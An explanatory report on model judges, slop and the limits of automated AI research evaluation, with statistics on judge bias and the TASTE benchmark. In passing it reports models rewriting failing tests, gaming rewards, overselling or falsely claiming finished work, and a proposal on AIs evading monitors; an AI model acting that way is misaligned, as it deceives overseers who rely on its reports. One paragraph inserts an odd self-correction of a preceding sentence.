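# AI judges, debate and slop: can models supply the judgement that scaled-up AI research needs?

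## Why large-scale AI research needs judgement, and what slop means

A model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that scores a piece of work or chooses between several. Developers use model judges because language models can now produce research ideas, experiments, code and papers faster than people can read them. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the output of one such system, FARS, which takes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript itself. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a leading proposal goes much further and would have AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

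Somebody has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, whether an argument holds and whether code is fit to build on, and most of these decisions can't be checked automatically. Can model judges make them, either alone or after a debate in which other models argue opposite sides? If they can't, does more computation mostly produce slop, meaning output that looks finished but is poor in substance, or that takes its user more work to check and repair than it is worth? The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, disagree about how much automated research has achieved so far.

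### One project from idea to paper

Suppose a team wants to train a small language model on less text, and suspects it can throw out repetitive web pages without making the model less accurate. At the idea stage, a program can do little more than search for earlier work. The team has to decide whether the question matters and whether any likely answer would change what people do. This takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell in advance which research is worth doing and how to approach it.

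The next step is to design the experiment. A program can confirm that the filtered and unfiltered runs use the same model and number of training steps, but it takes judgement to notice that the filter happens to keep pages resembling the test questions, which would make the comparison unfair.

Then the team writes the code. Unit tests give a clear pass or fail by running a function on known inputs and comparing the result with the expected one. They don't show whether a colleague could change the filter next month without breaking something else. Training is the easiest part to watch, because a program can log the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text.

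Suppose the filtered model ends up slightly more accurate. A program can compute the margin of error, but that does not settle whether the result would hold for a larger model or whether this was the right test of accuracy. When the team writes the paper, software can check the numbers in the tables against the logs and confirm that the cited works exist, but a reader has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

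The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024), named the two ends of this range crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues define a crisp task as one with clear criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many tasks have both crisp and fuzzy parts. Automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, looks crisp but requires judgement about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

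Researchers can sometimes make a fuzzy goal checkable by picking a number to stand for it. Anthropic's project on *automated alignment researchers* did this for the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

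A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches its full ability scores 1. A program can compute this score, so an AI agent can try hundreds of methods and see which raise it. But the weak teacher stands in for humans and the strong student for models that nobody has built yet, and nobody can calculate how good those stand-ins are. Choosing the score therefore still takes judgement, which people supply at present. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose such scores eventually, in which case a flaw in one would affect all the research that used it as a target.

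### Slow facts and matters of standards

A hard-to-verify task is one whose result no cheap, trusted check can mark right or wrong. The label covers two rather different situations.

By spending a lot of money and waiting, the team could learn whether the filter will still help on a model a hundred times larger. But no experiment would settle whether the filter code is well designed, because that depends on what the people who maintain the code want from it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* that maintainers of open-source software consider not only technical correctness but also whether a contribution fits the project's conventions, design and architecture. The maintainers of two projects could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same code.

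This affects what it means to say that a model judge is accurate. When there is a fact to check, researchers can wait for the outcome and count how often the judge predicted it correctly, but when there are only standards, they can count only how often the judge agrees with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It explicitly uses human judgement as the truth, because much of that research concerns future systems or hidden properties such as deception. Since people often disagree, it looks for cases where they agree. A model that did well on such a test would share the preferences of experienced researchers, but the result wouldn't show whether the proposals they prefer would have worked.

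Experts can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Anyone who doubted the aether would have scored badly on a test of "physics taste" built on expert agreement in 1880. Their paper therefore further divides fuzzy tasks by how well people can supervise them. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably enough for their verdicts to be used in training. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so rewarding agreement with it can mean rewarding its errors. Physicists abandoned the aether because they could run experiments and correct themselves. This works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, and a lab that wrongly believes a powerful AI is safe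 may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Some questions fall between the two situations. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict, before anyone tries an approach, whether it will pay off. It measures this by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to a paper's citation counts over time. Anyone can count citations, but they partly reflect what other researchers happened to like. Conversely, "good design" in code is a standard, but someone could measure the hours that the next programmer loses to a bad design.

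### The two jobs of a judge

One of the judge's jobs is to choose among outputs at run time. Developers can give a model extra computation after training, called test-time compute, for instance by letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute or by running fifty copies on one problem. A simple way to use test-time compute is best-of-N, in which the model generates N outputs, the judge scores them and the developers keep the top one. The team with the web-page filter might ask for 20 proposals and read only the winner. A true positive is a sound proposal that the judge accepts, and a false positive is a bad one that it accepts, such as a plan to evaluate the filter on the same pages that the team used to tune it. The team may lose weeks to a false positive.

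The other job is supplying the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Using an automatic check as the reward is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, a model writes a sorting function and gets a point if the function passes every unit test. Where no automatic check exists, a model judge's verdict can be the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model might draft a research proposal, for instance, and its reward is a second model's mark out of ten.

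Either reward can go wrong through reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the signal instead of doing the task well. For example, a coding model can rewrite the tests, and a proposal-writing model can pad its drafts with confident numbers if its judge favours them. A judge's blind spot does more harm in training than in a single choice, because training rewards each output that exploits the blind spot and so makes the model more likely to produce others like it.

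### What counts as slop

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, note that "slop" has no agreed definition and that judgements of it are partly subjective. The programmer Simon Willison, on the *slop* page of his weblog, applies the word to AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", which is mostly a complaint about the person who shared it. The essay *on slop 1* distinguishes bad thinking from the recognisable AI style, which can accompany good or bad thinking. For research, neither the sharer's manners nor the style matters very much, because a proof written in grating prose can still be sound, and a team can request a paper, review it carefully and still be fooled.

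*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful description of slop for this report, although it is mainly about culture and defends some slop as worth having. It describes typical slop as superficially competent with little substance underneath, far less work to produce than it would be without AI, and easy to mass-produce. Superficially competent work can pass a quick check, and the other two properties mean there will be a lot of it to check.

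Oh and colleagues define scientific slop as recurring breakdowns in how the reasoning connects across a paper, even though each part may look plausible alone. The signs they describe include claims that nothing earlier in the paper leads up to, tables that no other section mentions, citations that never explain how the earlier work relates to the new, and results given only in aggregate, without a concrete example. A paper with none of these signs could still be wrong, and a dull but correct paper could show several.

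Code slop often passes its tests. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) gives examples. When two parts of a program sometimes finish in the wrong order, the model adds a short delay that hides the fault most of the time. When a test fails because the program is broken, the model rewrites the test to accept the broken behaviour. One developer described an AI that invented external services and then built matching fake versions of them to test against.

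Accurate work can still be slop if checking it takes too much effort. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared, but that he still received many accurate AI-assisted ones, often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Stenberg does not call these reports slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues do call their verbosity slop, because it adds to the reviewer's work without helping anyone assess the finding. The second half of the definition of slop supports Baltes and colleagues only when checking a report takes more effort than the bug is worth, which would rarely be the case for a serious security flaw.

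In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) complains that AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These faults are harder to spot than excessive length, and a judge that relies on such a system's own summary starts from a false account of the work.

### Could slop mislead alignment research?

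In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) discusses fellow AI safety researcher John Wentworth's argument that slop is the most likely cause of catastrophe, rather than scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a hidden objective. In Wentworth's scenario, a lab asks an early but powerful AI how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The answer looks fine at first glance, but the lab cannot test it safely because that would require building the superintelligence. The lab therefore adopts a solution that does not work, lets its AI keep improving its successors, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

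Demski finds this plausible, partly from trying to use models in mathematical research. A model would return a proof that seemed right until Demski noticed that one step assumed the conclusion. Errors in newer models' proofs took longer to find, which suggested that the models favoured convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflicted. These examples date from early 2025, so they don't show what current models can prove. Proofs are also an easier case, as a footnote in the post partly concedes. A mathematician can ask for a version that a computer can check and count it as a failure if the model doesn't provide one, but nobody can do this with an argument that a future AI will be safe.

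The post's remedy is to make models more coherent. A model that shows knowledge in one context should use it wherever it is relevant, and should recognise the limits of what it knows. This work would probably also make AI more capable, but Demski thinks safety researchers should consider doing and publishing it.

A commenter under the post objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail in the same way, so it would never build the dangerous successor. The commenter also argued that people will build a superintelligence before they can align one, whether their AI assistants respond with slop or with an honest "I don't know", because only the building allows trial and error. On this view, reducing slop amounts to making AI more powerful sooner.

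Demski answers that a lab can quickly test whether a proposed improvement raises performance now, and discard the ones that don't, but long-term effects are much harder to test. Selection and training can therefore make an AI good at changes with quick, measurable benefits while it stays unreliable about their later consequences. This seems a good reply to the first point, since it explains how one system could make progress and still produce slop.

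(Correction to the last sentence, which came out garbled: it should read "That is a real reply on the first point, since it explains how progress and slop could coexist in one system.")

The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. Demski accepts that the case for sharing such work depends on labs preferring "I don't know" to a convincing wrong answer. He also agrees that if labs would press on despite their own AI's doubts, sharing almost any insight into capabilities is a bad idea.

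Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry without relying on Wentworth's story. They argue that training on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Some of those errors will be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Errors can also arise when people combine papers that are individually sound. Suppose that ten papers each halve the odds that the next model is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they cut the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten rest on the same false assumption about how models behave, they may barely cut the odds at all, and a judge that reads them one at a time could miss the problem.

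## How a model judge reaches a verdict and where it errs

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the work under review and some context, such as the task, a marking scale or a correct answer. It replies with a verdict that a program can read. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C the context and ŷ the verdict. Developers use these verdicts to choose outputs, supply rewards, compare models and filter training data.

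### From prompt to number

In the simplest format, the judge sees one output and returns a mark. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate hundreds of sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Each judge read a sentence and a scale and returned a number, which a program converted to a common scale from 1 to 7. The choice of scale affected the marks. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences as 0.31 points more toxic than people did, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range.

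In a comparison, the judge sees the task and two outputs, labelled A and B, and returns A, B or "tie". A program counts the wins over many tasks, so a model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. A win rate doesn't show whether either output was any good. For example, the team with the web-page filter could learn which of two proposals the judge prefers even if both would waste the team's time.

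When a model judge marks against a rubric, it takes an output and a criterion, such as "the proposal names a baseline", and returns yes or no. The score is the share of criteria met, often with more weight on the important ones.

Developers can also pool verdicts from several models, or from several runs of one model. A program then takes the majority vote or the median mark, or rejects the output if enough verdicts are negative.

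### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To check a judge, researchers usually have people label the same outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them. This count can flatter the judge when most of the outputs are good. Suppose that people and a judge both label 100 comments on students' code:

| | People: valid | People: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Judge: invalid | 4 | 2 | 6 |
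| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The model judge agreed with people on 90 of 100 comments but caught only two of the eight invalid ones. A judge that accepted every comment would have agreed with them on 92.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its overall rates. Here both would choose "valid" with probability 0.94 × 0.92 and both would choose "invalid" with probability 0.06 × 0.08, for a total of about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

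The same raw agreement can also come with a high kappa. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had two groups of people label the same outputs. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and kappa was 0.81, because "yes" and "no" were about equally common. Peng and colleagues score their judges by balanced accuracy, which also keeps a very common label from inflating the score. It averages the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge in the table would get about 60%.

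Neither measure means much without knowing how well people agree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares judges with people on two datasets. On the first, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75, while people reached 0.92. On the second, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.62, but this was arguably the better result because people reached only 0.56.

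### Order, length and style

A judge that compares two outputs may favour whichever comes first. To measure this, researchers swap the two and count how often the verdict changes. Yang and colleagues did so in an audit of eight judges: four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Their data were 419 deliberately tricky comparisons from LLMBar, 894 comparisons from PandaLM, 1,997 from Chatbot Arena (which records people's preferences between chatbot answers) and 200 single answers to technical questions.

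On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but it affected all of them. Newer and larger judges were not always better. The four MiniMax releases showed no reliable improvement from one to the next, and the largest Qwen3 scored 21 points higher than the smallest on LLMBar but one point lower on PandaLM. None of the eight judges was a leading model in 2026, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the best current judges.

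The swap test shows that a verdict is unstable but doesn't fully explain why. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a wording. They wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position both times in 58 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same position in 32 pairs but the same answer in 27, so it also had steady preferences between answers of equal quality.

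A stricter prompt can suppress these false preferences, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B such a prompt, its false preferences on the equal pairs fell from 26% to zero. But where one answer met one more requirement than the other, it picked the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and mostly declared a tie instead. The prompt seems to have raised the model's threshold for expressing any preference, with little sign that it improved the model's judgement.

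Researchers measure a judge's preference for length by adding words to an answer without adding content. Yang and colleagues attached the same harmless passage of padding to answers, and their measure of bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at the research organisation RAND to automate many such tests. The tool either paraphrases an output or changes its length or spacing, which should leave its mark unchanged, or rewrites it so that the mark should reverse. It then counts how often the judge gives the expected mark. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on small samples from four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. Llama, by far the cheapest, matched or beat the others on most benchmarks.

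Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout disturb judges more than changes of wording. When judges marked student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected mark to 60% of paraphrased essays but only 35% of essays with altered spacing between paragraphs. This is weak evidence because each test used ten essays and the judges gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so most of the apparent effect of layout could be ordinary inconsistency. The result was reversed on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, where the figures were 73% to 83% for altered layouts and 58% for paraphrases.

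A judge may also favour its own writing, or that of models from the same family. This is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers need an outside standard, such as experts' marks, to check whether the judge overrates its own answers more than it overrates other models' answers. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of 340 law exams, cites evidence of both kinds of favouritism. Its main results combine the marks of three inexpensive judges from different developers, which limits the influence of any one model's preferences.

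### Reluctance to reject

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, mostly at the National University of Singapore, measured how readily model judges accept bad work. They had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code the student had not written. All 14 models then judged the comments.

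Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. As in the table above, overall accuracy barely reflected this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%, so its higher catch rate may be due more to strictness than to perceptiveness.

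These models are from 2025 or earlier, and later studies suggest that leniency varies a lot with the model and the task. In one test, Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of an AI agent's actions so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, while the other three judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed four of 16 records that should have passed. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had three models mark the same set of statements as pass or fail. Claude 4.6 Opus passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 passed 41.7%. Replacing the judge could therefore change an AI system's score by more than 20 points.

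Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same variation in a task where judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. The judges saw a difficult exam question, a model's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether the model was right. The share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers differed by up to 56 percentage points between models, and a more detailed prompt could lower it by 29 points. The accuracy figure is probably a little high, because the researchers took a verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore have counted as correct.

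### Why extra judges often add little

One remedy for lenient judges is to give more weight to the ones that object. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, a rule they call a minority veto. They then used the pooled verdicts to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote, taken after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. The minority veto reduced it to 2.8.

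The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. The estimate was good because wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections partly cancelled out. A developer could use the estimate to decide which model writes better comments overall, but a student would still see most of the bad ones. The researchers also needed expert labels to find the best threshold, which was four. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid comments that all 14 judges missed.

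Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Yang and colleagues measured where real judges fall between these extremes. They ran one judge several times on each item and calculated ρ, the correlation between its errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 or more for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Their voting model gives each item its own probability of a correct vote. When ρ is high, that probability is close to 0 or 1 for most items, so the votes on an item mostly agree. With ρ = 0.7 and three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model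 predicts that the majority is right about 80.5% of the time. Its predictions for real panels were within two points of their measured accuracy. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, possibly because they all worked from the same prompt.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On 92 items from the medical benchmark HealthBench that a specialised decision model had marked wrongly, three language models repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. The median of the three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because that judge was chosen with hindsight. In Dev and colleagues' test on agent records, the best panel of three exactly matched the best single judge.

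Pooling votes sometimes helps. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge improved its accuracy, especially on long coding tasks, though nearly all the gain came within the first three to five votes. Repetition averages out random variation but doesn't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. Mixed panels look more promising, because the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, judges this accurate would overlap by only about 4% and 7% if their errors were independent, so even these judges seem to fail together several times more often than they would by chance.

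### How far a few human labels can correct a judge

Another approach is to keep the biased judge and correct its average. Suppose a share g of a model's comments is valid, and the judge accepts a share t of valid comments and rejects a share r of invalid ones. Then:

share accepted = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Expert labels for a few models give estimates of t and r, which a program can use to solve for g for a new, unlabelled model. Jain and colleagues cut the method's largest error from 15.8 points without any labels to 1.2 points with labels for five models.

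When the judge is lenient, a small change in its acceptance rate produces a much larger change in the corrected estimate. With t = 0.96 and r = 0.25, if the share of comments the judge accepts rises from 93% to 94%, the estimated share that are valid rises by almost five points, from about 86% to about 90%. The method also assumes that t and r are the same for every model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by using bounds on the judge's error rates and allowing them to differ between kinds of output.

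In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how much human labelling such corrections could save at most. They first show why a judge that usually agrees with people can still mislead. The judge in the table reports that 94% of comments are valid when the truth is 92%. A worse model might make 100 comments, of which only 50 are valid. With the same t and r, the judge would wrongly accept about 37 of the invalid comments, wrongly reject about two valid ones, and report that 85% are valid. It would therefore report a gap of nine points between the two models when the real gap is 42.

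A judge can even rank models in reverse order. This would happen if a judge marked exam answers by comparing them with its own, and each new model got everything right that the judge did, plus some questions that the judge got wrong. Every extra correct answer would disagree with the judge's and count as a mistake, so the best model would come last. In general, if researchers know only that a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, they can rely on its ranking of two models only when the true scores differ by more than 20 points.

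The standard correction uses many verdicts from the judge and a few human labels. If the judge accepts 94% of 10,000 comments, and on 200 of them it accepts two points more than people do, the corrected estimate is 92%. This is right on average, but the two-point gap comes from only 200 comments and is itself uncertain. It is less uncertain when the judge and the people tend to accept and reject the same items. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the variance formula that Dorner and colleagues use implies that the best possible correction makes n human labels as informative as

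n / (1 − c²)

labels, where c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the judge in the table, c is about 0.24, so 100 human labels plus any number of its verdicts are worth about 106 human labels. Its 90% agreement with people has saved almost no work.

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is marking, c² can't exceed one half for simple right-or-wrong scores, and can't be much above one half in any other case they consider. The judge can therefore at most roughly double the value of the human labels. The rough reason is that when a judge marks a better model wrong, the judge is often the one that is mistaken. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, savings in human labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

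The limit does not apply to a judge with an answer key, because that judge is more accurate than the model it grades. It is most likely to apply when a developer has just trained its best model and has nothing better to judge it with. The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average score. It also treats human labels as the truth, so on a task that is hard to supervise, even a perfect correction would reproduce people's errors.

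### Rubrics as a way to make taste checkable

Rubrics are the main attempt to break taste into parts that a judge can check. Someone who can't define a good research report may still be able to list the facts it should cover, the sources it should use and the contradictions it should avoid. People usually write or check the criteria in advance. In DeepResearch Bench II, for example, the criteria come from reports written by experts.

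Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to test whether judges can apply such criteria. It contains 2,458 checks, each with a long output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 checks, the output is a "deep research" report, which a model wrote after searching for information. These reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 checks use records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens and include failed attempts and repairs.

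Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on deep research, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% on deep research and 90.5% on coding against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as the annotators. Most of the other judges did noticeably worse on coding, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85.0% and several smaller models stayed below 75%.

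Judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, a user asked a coding agent for a secret key. The agent refused but mentioned a hidden instruction. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided revealing hidden instructions, and the judge answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret. Judges were also less accurate when they had to apply several criteria at once. On coding, putting four or five criteria in one prompt lowered the accuracy of every judge tested, often by more than ten points.

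Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, report even closer agreement. They had a judge mark ten deep-research reports against 254 criteria, and five people with research experience reviewed each mark and the reasoning behind it. The reviewers called 97.5% of the marks reasonable, and all five endorsed the mark on 88.6% of the criteria. But they saw the judge's mark and reasoning before giving their own opinion, which makes it easy to go along with the judge. Reviewers can also call a mark reasonable when they would have chosen a different one. RuVerBench is a better guide to accuracy because people labelled the outputs independently.

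Judges have done well on some other tasks too. When rating sentiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were on average within 0.07 points of the human ratings on the seven-point scale. In *LEXam*, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human experts in marking law exams.

In all of these tasks, the judge had the evidence in front of it, somebody had decided in advance what counted as good, and people largely agreed with each other when they applied that standard. None of the tasks required the judge to decide which question was worth asking. The judges matched human ratings less closely where people agreed less with each other. Human raters were less consistent about toxicity than about sentiment, and the judges' ratings of individual sentences were also further from the human average on toxicity.

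Peng and colleagues note that rubrics have also become a standard source of rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge marks each output against the criteria, and a program adds up the marks to give the reward. A report that meets seven criteria out of ten gets a higher reward than one that meets three, so the model gets some guidance before it can do the whole task well. But if the judge accepts partial evidence, training will tend to produce reports with just enough evidence to get the marks.

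### What a rubric leaves out

Before building RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some depended on personal preference, and others needed information the annotators didn't have. This was sensible, since measuring a judge's accuracy requires reliable labels, but it means the scores describe the part of quality that was already easy to check. They also show only whether judges can apply a criterion, not whether it was the right one to use.

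Adding up scores on separate criteria is a crude way to measure quality. A proposal for the web-page filter could state a hypothesis, name a baseline, estimate its costs and cite the relevant work, but still test the filter on the pages used to tune it. If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the proposal fails only the one covering that flaw, it scores 90%, though a human reviewer would reject it. The team could weight that criterion so heavily that failing it means rejection, but only if somebody had foreseen the flaw when writing the rubric.

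In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on a task that depends on understanding what somebody meant. They had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the explanations on set criteria, including coherence and faithfulness to the text, and people rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and clarity. The judge gave 59 of the 60 the top mark for coherence, so its coherence scores were almost no help in identifying the better explanations.

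The judge's marks for faithfulness varied more, but often in the wrong direction. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model explained that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for adding something the speaker hadn't explicitly said. When another speaker said only "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model described the speaker as having extensive experience in education. The judge gave this 5, while people gave it 2.22. The judge had a definition of faithfulness to work from, but applied it too literally to recognise the better reading. The sample is small and the judge is an old model, so a newer one might well do better.

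## How well models judge research proposals and papers

Choosing a research project is harder to check than marking a report against a list of facts, because nobody has done the work yet. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well models make this choice for AI safety research. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. How well these scores measure the models' judgement depends on where the preference labels came from.

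### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. They started with 93 human-written project ideas from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each idea, Opus 4.6 generated a question that might have prompted it, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail in use. The researchers settled on 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each. Model graders and an AI agent, with some human review, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. One of these proposed testing whether an AI trying to evade a monitoring system gains useful information from having run inside it, where it could detect clues such as delays.

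Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

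Since the two pairs discussed the proposals separately, Baig and colleagues could check one against the other. They took each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and counted how often the members of the other pair shared it, ignoring ties:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
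| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so before they talked, these researchers agreed little more often than chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement. It was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and the 68% figure is based on about 60 comparisons. Still, talking seems to have done more than average out random variation, because agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores.

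Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by cause. In about a third of them, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix all of these. Another 44% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. In one of these, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, the other found it unoriginal, and they agreed to disagree.

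For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs of proposals written for different questions, which gave them 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals were written for the same question in 18 pairs and for different questions in the other 74.

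### How people score on the same test

For many of the pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion. For each proposal, they drew a score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the label favoured the proposal with the higher score. Excluding ties, it did 77% of the time.

This figure could be slightly too low, because the two scores often come from different people, some of whom mark more harshly. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement. The figure also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When they removed pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

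Disagreement between people also limits what a perfect judge could score. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 77%, p is about 0.87, so a judge that always found the right answer would match the labels about 87% of the time. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because the labels came from strongly confident researchers, while the check included researchers of any confidence. At the original 53% agreement, p would be about 0.62, so a perfect judge would have scored only about 62%, and its score would not have distinguished it from Fable 5.

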